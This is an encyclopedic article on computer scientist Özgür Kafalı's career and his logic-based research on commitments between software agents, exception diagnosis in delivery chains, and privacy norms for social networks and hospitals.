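# Özgür Kafalı: career and research from Boğaziçi University to the University of Kent

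## Career, collaborators and service to the field

Özgür Kafalı is a computer scientist at the University of Kent in Canterbury, England, who works on multiagent systems, cyber security and privacy. He began in artificial intelligence in Istanbul, working on programs that trade and make promises to one another, and later turned to the rules that organisations such as hospitals set for their staff and software. On his undated Kent home page, *Özgür Kafalı*, he describes his interest as the human and social side of cyber security and names formal logic as his tool for it.

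In this field, an agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation and decides for itself what to do. A multiagent system consists of several interacting agents, each with its own goals. A commitment is a promise by one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor) to bring something about if a condition holds, as when a shop's agent promises a buyer's agent delivery within a week if the buyer pays. A norm is a directed social rule between parties, such as a commitment, an authorisation or a prohibition. A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and software working together under shared rules, such as a hospital with its doctors, record system and privacy policy. Because a commitment is one kind of norm, Kafalı's early work on promises between programs is related to his later work on rules in hospitals.

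### Istanbul and Bologna

The dates of Kafalı's degrees and posts come from two of his own CVs, one from North Carolina State University, written in about 2017, and one he kept at Kent, with entries up to 2020. The CVs agree on every degree and post that appears in both.

Kafalı took all three of his degrees at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, starting with a bachelor's in computer engineering in 2004. For his final project, under Fikret Gürgen, he classified irregular heartbeats in ECG recordings with hidden Markov models, statistical models used to infer a sequence of unobserved states from a sequence of measurements. He next worked with medical data eight years later, in his first postdoctoral post.

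He was a senior developer at the insurer Yapı Kredi Sigorta from April 2004 to October 2006, then a software engineer at Telenity, also in Istanbul, from November 2006 to February 2008. While working, he also studied for a master's in systems and control engineering, which he finished in 2007. His thesis was on trust, meaning how an agent can model and learn which other agents it should rely on. Pınar Yolum supervised it and later his doctorate. The Agent Reputation and Trust Competition, where teams entered agents that had to judge one another's reliability, provided a rough public test of the trust work. His team's agents Frost and Blizzard took third place in 2006 and 2007 respectively. His first publication, a 2006 workshop paper with Yolum on strategies for the same competition, appeared while he was still at the insurer.

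Four months after leaving Telenity, he became a project scholar. The Scientific and Technological Research Council of Turkey supported him during his doctorate from June 2008 to June 2010 and again from September 2011 to July 2012, and the Turkish State Planning Organization did so from February 2009 to July 2012. He does not name the projects. He completed his doctorate in 2012 with a thesis on how agents can reason about exceptions, or unexpected situations in their dealings with others. He also wrote with Yolum and Akın Günay, in 2012 and 2014, about detecting privacy violations on social networks, so he was working on privacy well before he held a post in security.

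From March to June 2010 he was a visiting researcher at DEIS, an engineering department of the University of Bologna. Later that year he published a paper with Paolo Torroni and Federico Chesani on working out why a commitment has failed. He and Torroni published four more papers in 2011, two of them with Francesca Toni as a third author, followed by a journal article in 2012 and another in 2018.

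### Two postdoctoral posts

Kafalı moved to Royal Holloway, University of London, in August 2012, the month after his Turkish support ended. He worked there as a postdoctoral researcher until December 2014 on Commodity12, a diabetes project funded by the European Union's FP7 research programme. The first large paper from the project, in 2013, had eleven authors and described a system to help patients and doctors manage the disease.

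His main collaborator at Royal Holloway was Kostas Stathis. Besides their diabetes research, they worked with Bedour Alrayes, Jack Hopkins and Damian Wood to build agents that negotiate and trade in electronic markets. This work went back to Kafalı's interests in Istanbul and had no obvious tie to the medical project. In 2014, a paper on recognising patients' activities was nominated for best paper at PRIMA, a multiagent conference, and one on simulating simultaneous negotiations won a best student paper award. Kafalı also did a little teaching, with tutorials and coursework for a multiagent systems course, and jointly supervised one doctoral student, one master's student and two undergraduates.

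He lists no post for the first four months of 2015. In May of that year he joined North Carolina State University in Raleigh as a postdoctoral researcher on the Science of Security project, with support from the US National Security Agency, and stayed until December 2017. There he combined his work on agents with research on software security. He wrote with Munindar Singh and Nirav Ajmeri on models of norms, and with Singh and Laurie Williams on how people misuse systems and how data breaches happen.

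While in this post, he also spoke to privacy professionals about healthcare regulation and patient privacy breaches, at a 2017 meeting of the Carolina Privacy Officials Network and the International Association of Privacy Professionals. He gave a guest lecture in 2016 on Protection Poker, a game for estimating security risks in software, and taught a final-year course on privacy in 2017. He supervised a student for a year on NormDefense, a security card game, and three other undergraduates through a research programme of the US National Science Foundation.

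### Kent

Kafalı became a lecturer at Kent in January 2018. In the university's announcement, *New lecturer joins School of Computing* (22 January 2018), he said that he had always had an interest in cyber security and privacy research, "especially regarding human factors and sociotechnical systems". "Always" may be an overstatement, given his years of work on trust and trading agents, but his papers on social networks give the claim some support. His CVs show the change of emphasis. The one from Raleigh lists artificial intelligence first among his research interests and security and privacy last, while the one from Kent puts cyber security and privacy first and adds sociotechnical systems and requirements engineering (the study of how to establish what a piece of software must do).

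Kafalı's teaching has been broader than his research. Between 2018 and 2020 he lectured on databases and the web, software engineering, and computing law and professional responsibility, and in 2019–2020 he added object-oriented programming. His home page gives a similar list under slightly different names, including cyber law. In 2019 he gained Kent's Postgraduate Certificate in Higher Education, a teaching qualification. He supervised a master's student on an NCSC summer internship in 2018. He also lists three workshops on cyber security for small transport and logistics firms, in Ipswich, Tonbridge and Chelmsford, in the first half of 2019.

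Kafalı calls himself "Lecturer & Ethics Officer" at the top of the same CV, but gives no dates or duties for the second role. Ethics officers in university departments commonly handle the ethical review of research projects. Kafalı may have done the same, which would fit with the law and professional responsibility module.

The latest dated listing of Kafalı's job title is from 20 October 2020, when KirCCS, Kent's interdisciplinary research centre in cyber security, included him among its members as a Lecturer in Cyber Security. Two more recent sources link him to Kent but do not give his rank, so he may still be a lecturer or may have been promoted since 2020. *Accessing Semi-structured Data with RML and LLMs* (Karkee, Botoeva and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on turning medicines information into a form that computers can query, gives him a Kent affiliation and email address. Kent's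 repository record for the paper, which Elena Botoeva deposited on 9 May 2026, lists him among the university's authors.

dblp's *Özgür Kafali*, his page in a large and widely used computer science bibliography, still listed his affiliation as North Carolina State University when it was updated on 29 January 2026. This is almost certainly out of date, since he left Raleigh in December 2017 and his record at Kent since then contradicts it.

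### Collaborators

The bibliography is more useful for showing whom he has worked with. It lists 47 entries for him up to 2025, including the thesis and one preprint, and the people below co-wrote most of them. An entry with several of these co-authors counts once for each.

| Collaborator | Where the joint work began | Joint entries | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pınar Yolum | Boğaziçi, as his supervisor | 10 | 2008–2018 |
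| Akın Günay | Boğaziçi, with Yolum | 3 | 2012–2014 |
| Paolo Torroni | The Bologna visit | 7 | 2010–2018 |
| Francesca Toni | The doctoral years, with Torroni | 2 | 2011 |
| Kostas Stathis | Royal Holloway | 12 | 2013–2019 |
| Munindar Singh | North Carolina State | 14 | 2016–2024 |
| Laurie Williams | North Carolina State | 6 | 2016–2020 |
| Nirav Ajmeri | North Carolina State | 5 | 2016–2020 |

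The table counts entries, not separate results. The ten with Yolum include a guest editorial and a 2009 paper listed twice, once for the workshop and once for the book that followed. Even so, the table shows that Kafalı tends to keep his collaborators after he changes jobs. The clearest case is Singh, with whom he continued to work for more than six years after leaving Raleigh. Researchers elsewhere joined them: Reyhan Aydoğan, Furkan Arslan and Catholijn Jonker for a 2021 article on negotiating norms, and Geeta Mahala, Hoa Khanh Dam and Aditya Ghose for a 2023 article on making multiagent systems resilient.

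Kafalı has written few papers with colleagues at Kent, and they came late. dblp lists a 2022 preprint on children's apps with Virginia Franqueira, a fellow lecturer in cyber security, and Jessica Annor, and the 2025 paper with Shikhat Karkee, Botoeva and Anna Jordanous. His output has also slowed, from seven entries in 2016 to one a year from 2021 to 2025.

### Conferences, editing and reviewing

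The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) is the main conference for work on agents. Kafalı has two separate connections with it, which are easy to confuse because a search for his name and the conference returns both.

Kafalı served on the AAMAS programme committee, the researchers who review the conference's submissions, in 2017, 2018 and 2019. AAMAS's *Program Committee* (2017) lists him in the main track, affiliated with North Carolina State. AAMAS (2018) and AAMAS (2019) list him again, now at Kent. Yolum, Günay and Singh served with him in 2017 and 2018, and Ajmeri in 2019. He is not on the *Programme Committee* for 2021 or 2023, and the lists cited here don't show whether he served in 2020 or 2022.

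He is an author of five entries in the main AAMAS proceedings, none of them a full-length paper. Two are two-page extended abstracts from 2011, one written with Torroni and the other with Torroni and Toni. A third extended abstract, from 2014, describes a negotiation strategy he developed with Alrayes and Stathis; a journal published the full account four years later. The 2015 entry accompanied a demonstration of software for running tournaments between game-playing agents. The last, from 2024, is a three-page summary of the 2023 article with Mahala, Singh and others. He also presented at workshops attached to the conference in 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014, but these select their own papers, which are not part of the main proceedings. His full-length conference papers have appeared at general AI meetings, such as ECAI in 2014 and AAAI in 2017, and at software engineering ones, such as ICSE in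 2017.

Kafalı also lists committee work for AAAI, ECAI and several smaller conferences, mostly without years. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) named him a distinguished programme committee member in 2018, the only honour among these roles. In 2016 he co-organised PrAISe, an international workshop on artificial intelligence for privacy and security. He was then lead guest editor of a special section on the same theme in *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology*, published in 2018 and edited with Yolum, Natalia Criado, Martin Rehak and Jose Such. Also in 2018, he was finance chair of HotSoS, a symposium on the science of security, where he had presented work from Raleigh in 2016 and 2017.

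His CV from about 2017 lists twelve journals for which he had reviewed, and the later one lists twenty-five. The additions include three established journals in software engineering, a field that had barely appeared in his record before 2015. He has also reviewed grant applications for Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council.

In 2018 he also took part in "Normative Multi-Agent Systems – Responsibility of Autonomous Systems", a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts small research meetings in computer science. Judging by its title, the seminar probably dealt with who should answer for what a program does when it decides for itself, a subject that fits his work on norms and broken commitments. Kafalı records only that he participated, and mentions no talk or position of his own.

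## Logical work on broken commitments between agents

Kafalı began by studying trust between agents, the subject of his master's thesis and of the competitions where his team twice came third. Judging by the titles in *Pınar Yolum's Publications*, he and Yolum last wrote about trust in 2008.

An agent can choose its partners carefully and still be let down. Even a shop with a perfect record will deliver late if a bank is slow to report a payment. From 2009, Kafalı worked on what an agent can do about such problems.

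### Commitments with dates

Kafalı started from Munindar Singh's account of a commitment as a relation between two parties that can exist whatever either of them believes or intends. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh recalls that researchers in the 1980s had instead tried to explain commitments by the agents' beliefs and intentions. Singh's account suits a market where programs from different makers trade with one another, because a customer's agent can check whether a book arrived but can't look inside the shop's agent.

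A common notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). A shop's promise to deliver a book to a customer who pays is then:

C(shop, customer, paid, delivered)

The shop creates the commitment by making the offer. Until the customer pays, the commitment is conditional and the shop cannot break it. Payment turns it into an unconditional debt, which the shop fulfills if the book arrives and violates if it doesn't. Singh also allows the shop to cancel the commitment or delegate it to a new debtor, and the customer to release the shop or assign the commitment to a new creditor.

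Without a deadline, it is hard to say when the shop has failed. *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2012) therefore gives the result a time window, following earlier work by Torroni and others. The commitment stays active until the result comes about or the window closes. If the window closes first, the debtor has violated the commitment. *COMODO* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2018) gives the condition a window too, so an offer can expire if the customer pays too late.

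Their example in 2012 was an online book order with four agents:

- The bank promises the customer to verify a payment within three days.
- The shop promises the customer to deliver within five days of the verification, provided the book is in stock.
- The courier promises the shop to deliver within three days of the shop's request.

They wrote these rules in the Reactive Event Calculus, a logic for stating which events make which facts true or false, with software that updates the facts as each event arrives. Agents who deal with each other share the terms of their contract, but each keeps its own record of what has happened and uses it to work out which commitments are in force. Two agents can therefore reach different answers.

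### Detecting and predicting exceptions

In his doctoral thesis, *Automated reasoning on exceptions in commitment-based multiagent systems* (2012), Kafalı divides exception handling into three tasks: detecting that something has gone wrong, diagnosing the cause, and predicting problems.

Kafalı also treats some situations as exceptions when no commitment has been violated. For example, the customer may want the book by day 7, when they leave on holiday, while the shop has until day 8 to deliver it. If the book arrives on day 8, the shop has kept its commitment, but the customer has already left. To detect this problem, the customer's agent has to compare events with its own expectations as well as with other agents' commitments. Kafalı and Yolum developed this idea in Pisagor (2016), a program that checks whether an agent's expectations are still attainable from its current state.

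Detection is also difficult because no agent sees the whole transaction. The customer knows what the shop promised but not what the courier promised the shop. In *Detecting Exceptions in Commitment Protocols* (2009), Kafalı and Yolum objected to earlier methods in which every participant knew the full protocol. In their framework, an agent starts from its own part and questions others to discover the contracts between them.

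To predict failures, Kafalı used model checking, which automatically searches a system's possible behaviours for one that violates a stated property. In the book order, the property might be that the book arrives by day 8. If the courier has until day 10, the search will find a future in which the courier keeps its promise but the book is late. The shop can then ask for faster delivery while there is still time. The search does not estimate how likely the failure is.

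*GOSU* (Kafali, Günay and Yolum, 2014) presents an algorithm that checks, while the system is running, whether an agent's commitments will be enough to achieve its goals.

### Misalignment and misbehaviour

Kafali, Chesani and Torroni presented the first version of the diagnosis in *What Happened to My Commitment?* (2010), and the 2012 article gives the full account. They distinguish two causes. In misbehaviour, a debtor has failed to do what it promised, intentionally or not. In misalignment, the debtor and the creditor hold different versions of the same commitment.

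Kafalı and Torroni work through two versions of the book order. The customer has the same experience in both, with the book due on day 8 and arriving on day 10.

| | Slow bank | Late courier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Bank tells the customer that it has verified the payment | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Bank tells the shop | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| Shop asks the courier to deliver | Day 7 | Day 5 |
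| Delivery deadline in the customer's version | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Delivery deadline in the shop's version | Day 10 | Day 8 |
| Courier's deadline | Day 10 | Day 8 |
| Book arrives | Day 10 | Day 10 |

On day 9 the customer's agent finds that the deadline has passed and asks the shop for a diagnosis. The shop looks up its own commitments about the same delivery and compares their time windows with the customer's. How any two windows relate depends on whether one opens earlier than the other and whether it closes later, which gives four cases. Kafalı and Torroni prove that these cover every possibility by going through all 13 ways of arranging two intervals, though it follows directly from the two yes-or-no questions. The later closing date matters most here, because a debtor with a later deadline can be late without knowing it.

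The shop's answer depends on what it finds:

- If it has no record of such a commitment, the answer is misalignment, and there is no other version for the customer to adopt.
- If it has a version with a later deadline, has not broken it and has not delegated it, the answer is misalignment.
- If it has delegated the delivery with a deadline later than the customer's, and the delegated commitment is still active or already fulfilled, the answer is also misalignment.
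- If it has broken the commitment and delegated it to nobody, the answer is misbehaviour by the shop.
- If it has delegated the delivery with too late a deadline and the courier has missed even that, the answer is again misbehaviour by the shop.
- If it has delegated the delivery with a suitable deadline, it passes the question on to the courier, which makes the same checks.

In the slow-bank case, the shop finds that its own deadline and the courier's are both day 10. It reports a misalignment, and the customer adopts the later date, under which the book arrives on time. In the late-courier case, the shop finds that it had the same deadline as the customer and gave the courier the right date. It passes the question to the courier, which is the culprit because it missed its deadline and had delegated to nobody.

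The answer in the slow-bank case is correct, but nobody questions the bank, which caused the delay. The bank had promised the customer that it would verify the payment, and it did so on time, but it had promised the shop nothing. The customer therefore waits two extra days even though no agent broke a commitment it knew about. Kafalı and Torroni accept that adopting the later date means tolerating the delay, and suggest that the customer could ask for compensation.

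The diagnosis can also depend on when the customer asks. Suppose the shop knew that the book was due on day 8 and still gave the courier until day 10. By Kafalı and Torroni's definition of a correct diagnosis, this is misbehaviour by the shop. But under their rules, a customer who asks on day 9 is told there is a misalignment, because the courier's commitment is still active. If the courier misses day 10 and the customer asks on day 11, the answer changes to misbehaviour. The shop can therefore avoid blame for a bad handover as long as the courier meets the later date.

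### What the diagnosis guarantees

Kafalı and Torroni give short arguments for several properties of the procedure. It always ends, even if agents have delegated a task in a circle, because the agents skip commitments they have already checked. It is sound, meaning that if it returns a misbehaviour, some misbehaviour has occurred, and likewise for misalignment. But it stops at one fault, which they call a "restricted completeness". They argue that later faults can be treated as consequences of the first.

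I would not be general about that reason, since two faults can be independent.

Suppose the bank is slow and the courier then misses day 10 as well. A customer who asks on day 11 will be told that the shop misbehaved, because it gave the courier a later date than the customer had in mind, even though the shop acted on the only date it knew. This example shows why Kafalı and Torroni guarantee finding the right culprit only when there is a single misbehaviour and no misalignment.

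The two authors also assume that agents answer honestly and cooperate during a diagnosis, perhaps to protect their reputations. Each agent can delegate a commitment to only one other agent. The method doesn't work when an agent has crashed or gone offline, because that agent cannot take part. It also doesn't cover misunderstandings, such as the arrival of the wrong book. The authors ran their cases in j-REC, a tool for monitoring commitments, which shows that the rules work as a program but not how they would perform with thousands of orders.

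The main alternative came from Amit Chopra and Singh, who in 2009 proposed preventing misalignment by having the creditor tell the debtor as soon as the condition holds. The customer would forward the bank's confirmation to the shop on day 3, and both would then count from the same day. Kafalı and Torroni reply that this is wasteful if most orders go well, and that a late message would cause the same problem. Both points are fair, but one extra message per order seems a small burden, and a diagnosis on day 9 comes too late to get the book delivered by day 8.

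### Chains of delegation

A shop usually depends on several other firms, but the 2012 procedure follows only one line of delegation. Kafali and Torroni (2011), in *Social commitment delegation and monitoring*, had already begun to classify the ways agents delegate, and Comodo extends that work.

Kafalı and Torroni describe three basic forms of delegation in Comodo. In explicit delegation, a new debtor takes over the commitment to the customer. In implicit delegation, the shop remains committed to the customer and obtains a matching promise from a courier. In antecedent delegation, the customer gets someone else to meet the condition, as when a bank promises to make the payment. Each form has an inverse, in which the delegating agent offers a reward for the task, so that a courier offered a fee on delivery, for example, has a motive to deliver but no obligation.

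A delegation is improper if its time window goes beyond that of the original commitment. A courier given too late a deadline may still deliver on time, but the customer can look for such weak points before the deadline passes, whereas the earlier diagnosis began only after a violation.

Their case study is based on Amazon's next-day delivery, with time measured in hours from midnight. The customer pays at hour 12, so the parcel is due between hours 24 and 48. Amazon confirms the order to its packing office at hour 17, and the office packs it at hour 30, well within its own limit. The courier then has 24 hours to deliver, until hour 54, so it can keep its commitment to Amazon and still cause Amazon to break its commitment to the customer. The customer knows only about Amazon's commitment, so it asks Amazon about the problem. Amazon finds that the packing and courier commitments together run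 past the customer's deadline, and reports both commitments.

In a second run, Amazon confirms at hour 13 and the office packs at hour 16, which gives the courier until hour 40. Kafalı and Torroni conclude that there is no improper delegation. Read literally, their definition still implies one, because the courier's window opens at hour 22 and the customer's at hour 24. Few customers would mind a parcel two hours early, so the definition is probably stricter than they intended.

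The proofs for Comodo compare its results with those of an imaginary observer who can see every commitment. Soundness means that the observer would also find every improper delegation an agent reports. Completeness means that for every improper delegation the observer finds, some agent, not necessarily the customer waiting for the parcel, can start an inquiry that uncovers it. Both results assume that the underlying reasoning software is sound and complete, and the procedure relies on agents to answer one another's requests.

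Kafalı and Torroni acknowledge that they tested the work on one case from one domain, and that it handles commitments but not prohibitions or authorisations. They also note that their language cannot express "or", "not", or a promise to keep something true throughout a period.

### Privacy agreements on social networks

The thesis also applies commitments to online social networks, where the operator commits to its users, for example, to keep a user's location from everyone except friends. The operator can fail to do this even without a break-in or a software fault. If a friend posts a public photo that names the user and the café where they are sitting, strangers can work out the user's location, although the user never shared it.

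*PROTOSS* (Kafalı, Günay and Yolum, 2012) presents a tool for finding such leaks. The tool takes in the relations among users, their privacy agreements with the operator, and rules about what people can infer from what they see. In the example, one rule would be that a person named in a photo is at the place where it was taken. Protoss then uses model checking to find out whether the network will leak private information. The longer journal version, *Detecting and predicting privacy violations in online social networks* (2013, in print 2014), also covers prediction.

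To check for leaks, Protoss needs information about how users are connected, which an operator knows far better than any one user. In the delivery work, no agent needs such an overview, because a customer can diagnose a late book by asking the shop, which asks the courier. The result of a Protoss check also depends on the inference rules. If nobody has written a rule linking photos to places, Protoss will miss the leak in the café example.

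Yolum continued this line of research with Nadin Kökciyan. *PRIGUARD* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2016) describes a system in which an agent represents each user and manages the user's privacy requirements by creating commitments with the network. Kökciyan and Yolum evaluated the detection algorithm, which can search the network to different depths, on real social networks. They also built *PriGuardTool*, a web tool that lets users enter their privacy concerns and warns them when it detects a violation.

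## Models of norms tested by verification and simulation

A commitment can express what a social network owes its users, but a hospital also needs rules about what its staff may and must not do. In Raleigh, Kafalı, Singh and Ajmeri added authorisations and prohibitions to commitments, following a model of norms Singh published in 2013.

Software controls only part of what people do. In *AI for Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from Raleigh, Kafalı (2017) gives the example of a developer who builds perfect access controls for a healthcare application and then finds nurses sharing their passwords. A rule against sharing passwords won't stop every nurse, but it makes those who break it accountable.

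### Who answers to whom

A norm in this work has a type and four parts: a subject, an object, a condition and a result. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016), in *Revani*, illustrate the types with a doctor who needs a patient's record in an emergency. In slightly simplified notation:

| Type | Notation | Meaning | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A(doctor, hospital, emergency, view record) | In an emergency, the hospital authorises the doctor to view the record | Hospital to doctor |
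| Commitment | C(doctor, hospital, view record, log out) | A doctor who views a record commits to logging out afterwards | Doctor to hospital |
| Prohibition | P(doctor, hospital, always, disclose) | The hospital prohibits the doctor from disclosing the patient's information | Doctor to hospital |

A party is accountable here if the other party is entitled to demand an answer from it. The authorisation is unusual because it can be violated, which is impossible for a permission in most logics of permission. If an emergency occurs and the hospital's software locks the doctor out, the hospital has violated the authorisation and owes the doctor an explanation. The patient is not a party to any of the three norms, so a patient whose details leak cannot hold anyone accountable unless the designer adds a norm that names the patient.

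Norms can also conflict. Suppose the hospital prohibits doctors from viewing a record without the patient's consent, and an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency. The doctor would break the prohibition by opening the record, but the hospital would break the authorisation if it blocked the doctor. In his slides, Kafalı removes the conflict by applying the prohibition only when there is neither consent nor an emergency.

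### Revani: checking and revising privacy rules

Revani takes two inputs, a specification of the system and a list of requirements. Besides norms, the specification contains assumptions (nobody can be logged in during a power failure) and mechanisms, which are things the software does (a correct password lets a doctor log in). The designer writes each requirement in computation tree logic, which treats the possible futures of a system as the branches of a tree. In this logic, A means "on every branch" and E "on at least one", while G means "at all times" and F "at some time". The requirement that doctors log out becomes:

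AG(view record → AF not logged in)

The requirement is that whenever a doctor views a record, the doctor is eventually logged out in every possible continuation. An existing model checker, NuSMV, searches the tree for a branch that breaks this requirement, such as one where the doctor logs in, views a record and never logs out. It outputs either a pass or a counterexample.

The designer can run the check without any of the branches on which somebody breaks a norm, to see whether the norms would be enough to meet the requirements if everyone obeyed them, or keep those branches to see which requirements fail when somebody doesn't.

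If a requirement fails, a tool suggests a revision from a set of patterns, most of which make a norm stronger or weaker. An authorisation, prohibition or commitment is stronger if it applies in more situations. An authorisation is also stronger if it allows more, a prohibition if it forbids more, and a commitment if it demands more.

Kafalı and colleagues tried the tool on a disaster scenario drawn from HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. They set four requirements:

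- Disclose: doctors never disclose a patient's information to outsiders.
- Access: doctors can view records.
- Logout: doctors log out after viewing a record.
- Share: in a disaster, doctors can share a patient's information with the family.

The starting norms reflect common practice in emergency medicine before a 2003 revision of the HIPAA privacy rule. Kafalı's slides set out each step:

| Step | Norms | Requirements still unmet |
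|---|---|---|
| Start | A(doctor, hospital, consent, view record); P(doctor, hospital, always, share); P(doctor, hospital, always, disclose) | Access, Logout, Share |
| 1 | The authorisation now applies if the patient consents or the doctor has logged in | Logout, Share |
| 2 | The tool adds C(doctor, hospital, view record, log out) | Share |
| 3 | The tool removes the prohibition on sharing | None |

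The result passes every check, but it is looser than the scenario calls for. Any doctor who has logged in may now view a record without consent, even when there is no disaster. The prohibition on sharing is gone, although Kafalı and colleagues say that a doctor ordinarily needs consent to share. None of the four requirements protects patients from either change, so the model checker reports no error. It is also odd that Access fails at the start, because its formula, EF(view record), needs only one future in which a doctor sees a record, and a patient who consents would seem to provide one.

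The method is sound, meaning that any revision the tool suggests satisfies the requirement, but it is not complete, because the tool may miss a revision that would satisfy it. It also assumes that the requirements do not contradict one another. Passing verification does not show whether a doctor called away to another bed will remember to log out, or whether the hospital will act if the doctor forgets.

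### Kont: comparing sets of norms

Revani checks one set of norms at a time, while *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) compares two sets by their liveness and safety. In computing, liveness traditionally means that something good eventually happens, and safety means that nothing bad ever happens. No set of norms can guarantee either when people are free to break them, so *KONT* weakens both definitions. Liveness then means that the good thing happens unless somebody is held to account, and safety means that nothing bad happens without somebody being held to account.

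This concedes a lot, because a hospital that leaks a record still counts as safe if somebody is accountable for the leak. Kont leaves sanctions to later work, so it can identify who is accountable but cannot represent what happens to them.

The inputs are two sets of norms, along with lists of desired and undesired outcomes and an operating mode, which states what people can do in a given situation. In regular practice, patients can consent and doctors can log in, but patients cannot consent in a medical emergency and doctors cannot log in during a server failure. The method assumes that the designer has already removed any conflicts.

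Kont first works out what each set makes possible in the chosen mode. For example, if doctors may view a record only with consent, they can view it on a regular day but not in an emergency. Kont then treats one set as at least as live as another if it contains all the other's working commitments to desired outcomes, or stronger ones. A set in which doctors commit to prescribing for and treating every patient is more live than one in which they commit only to prescribing, and only after logging in. Kont compares safety in the same way, using prohibitions on undesired outcomes instead of commitments. It then orders the sets on each measure where possible. Additional patterns help the designer raise one measure, possibly while lowering the other.

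Kafalı and colleagues measured the tradeoff between liveness and safety by comparing a strict hospital, which never lets outside doctors operate, with a flexible one, which lets them operate when practice is not regular. The liveness score is the share of 48 possible surgical procedures that the norms support. The safety score is the share of those supported procedures that outside doctors do not perform.

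| Situation | Strict: liveness | Strict: safety | Flexible: liveness | Flexible: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

In the emergency, the strict norms allow 5 procedures and the flexible ones 35, of which outside doctors perform about 30. The scores show the tradeoff, but they depend heavily on how safety is measured. Every operation by an outside doctor counts against safety, even if the doctor harms no one and leaks nothing. In the server failure, the hospital with strict norms operates on nobody and gets a perfect safety score, although the formula then divides by zero. Kafalı and his coauthors say the results corroborate their theory, but since they wrote the norms and the scores, the exercise is better read as an illustration. A hospital would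 still have to decide how much privacy risk to accept for each extra operation.

### Desen: moving rules between people and software

*Desen* (Turkish for "pattern"), by Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019), extends Revani with patterns that move a rule from software to people or the reverse. An analyst starts with one or more draft specifications and a list of requirements, and checks the drafts with NuSMV. The analyst then simulates them, discards those that perform badly, revises the rest with the patterns and checks again. The resulting specification meets the requirements through norms, software or both.

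Suppose a hospital computer logs doctors out after 15 minutes of inactivity. Staff often get round controls that are too strict, for example by writing passwords down. The "normify" pattern extends the limit to two hours and adds a commitment by doctors to log out before leaving the computer unattended. In the reverse pattern, "mechanize", the hospital installs a plugin that clears a public computer's cache, instead of relying on doctors to clear it, and prohibits them from removing the plugin. Reports of data breaches inspired both patterns.

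Desen also repairs the loose result from Revani. In a new version of the emergency example, the designer splits a general prohibition on sharing into three. Doctors may then share information without consent only in an emergency, and only with the family or an outside doctor. A further norm prohibits outside doctors from passing it on. Desen also offers a software solution, based on the rule of thumb that software costs more than a norm but carries less risk. As printed, however, the software blocks all sharing without consent, even in emergencies, so it seems to prevent the sharing with families that one of the requirements calls for.

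#### The study with students

Kafalı and colleagues tested the patterns on 32 graduate students in computer science, although the percentages they give for the students' backgrounds match a group of 30. All the students learned how to write norms, and one of the two groups also received a guide to the patterns. The students worked on paper, and Kafalı and Ajmeri wrote the model answers and marked the work.

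On average, students with the patterns included 65% of the norms in the model answers, compared with 62% for students without the patterns. Of the norms they wrote, 67% were in the model answers, compared with 62%. They took 63 minutes, compared with 58. None of these differences was statistically significant. Students with little experience of conceptual modelling, or no knowledge of norms, did significantly better with the patterns, and the effect was large. But the result for students with no knowledge of norms is based on only about a dozen people.

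#### The simulation

The authors then simulated a community of 100 residents and one hospital under five sets of rules. They wrote three of these themselves and built the other two from the students' answers. They ran each set three times, for 10,000 steps, in eight settings that varied the number of doctors, the rates of illness and outbreaks, and how reliably outside doctors or the software did their part. The averages were:

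| Rules | Residents alive | Community health (0–100) | Unauthorised disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms only | 56.91 | 44.97 | 0.97 |
| Software only | 34.48 | 28.11 | Not given |
| Mixed | 59.15 | 46.65 | 0.19 |
| Students with patterns | 61.71 | 48.75 | 0.95 |
| Students without patterns | 57.63 | 45.55 | 0.97 |

The mixed rules, under which software stops doctors from publishing patient information online, led to significantly fewer disclosures than norms alone or the rules that students produced without patterns. Differences in survival and health were not significant in pairwise comparisons. Software alone did worst because it was unavailable 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the setting, sometimes while a doctor was treating a critically ill patient.

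The small lead for students with patterns comes from a commitment by doctors to inform families in an emergency. The simulation builds in the benefit of this commitment by giving a critically ill patient whose family knows a 25% chance of recovering in two steps instead of three. The selection of answers also helped this group. For the students without patterns, the authors used the answer on which the selected students agreed. For those with patterns, they added the extra commitment because it appeared in at least two answers. The resulting rules also authorise doctors to tell families at any time but prohibit them from doing so outside emergencies, a conflict that may be due to a misprint.

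The simulation cannot show how people would respond to the rules, because it fixes their level of compliance in advance. The hospital's own doctors obey 90% of the time, and outside doctors 70% or 90%, whatever the rules are. Yet the argument for normify is that people behave differently under strict controls and loose ones. Kafalı and colleagues say they wanted to compare the five sets, not to model healthcare realistically. Somebody would have to try a longer session limit in a hospital to find out whether it reduces password sharing.

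### Nova: negotiating a norm

In the methods described so far, a designer writes the rules for everyone. In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) let the parties negotiate the rules instead. Kafalı had already worked with Alrayes and Stathis on Conan, a strategy for an agent that conducts several negotiations at once (University of Kent, *Publications by Dr Özgür Kafalı*).

Nova's example is a dispute over patients' records between a government agency, which puts national security first, and a hospital, which puts privacy first. An agent negotiates for the hospital using the agency's latest offer (itself a norm), the weights the hospital gives to its values, and an ontology, which is a structured description of the subject that records which actions and conditions promote or harm each value.

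The agent looks for better norms by changing one part of the offer at a time: the parties, the condition or result, or the type. A change's score rises by the weight of each value it promotes and falls by the weight of each value it harms. The agent starts with the offers it prefers most and concedes as the deadline approaches. Among equally good options, it picks the one most like the agency's last offer. It accepts an offer that scores at least as well as the one it would make next. The negotiation ends with either an agreed norm or no agreement.

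In a sample negotiation, the agency asks for unrestricted access for all its staff, and the hospital responds with a prohibition. The agency again proposes an authorisation but limits it to cases of national security. The hospital keeps that condition and narrows the authorisation from the whole agency to a government officer.

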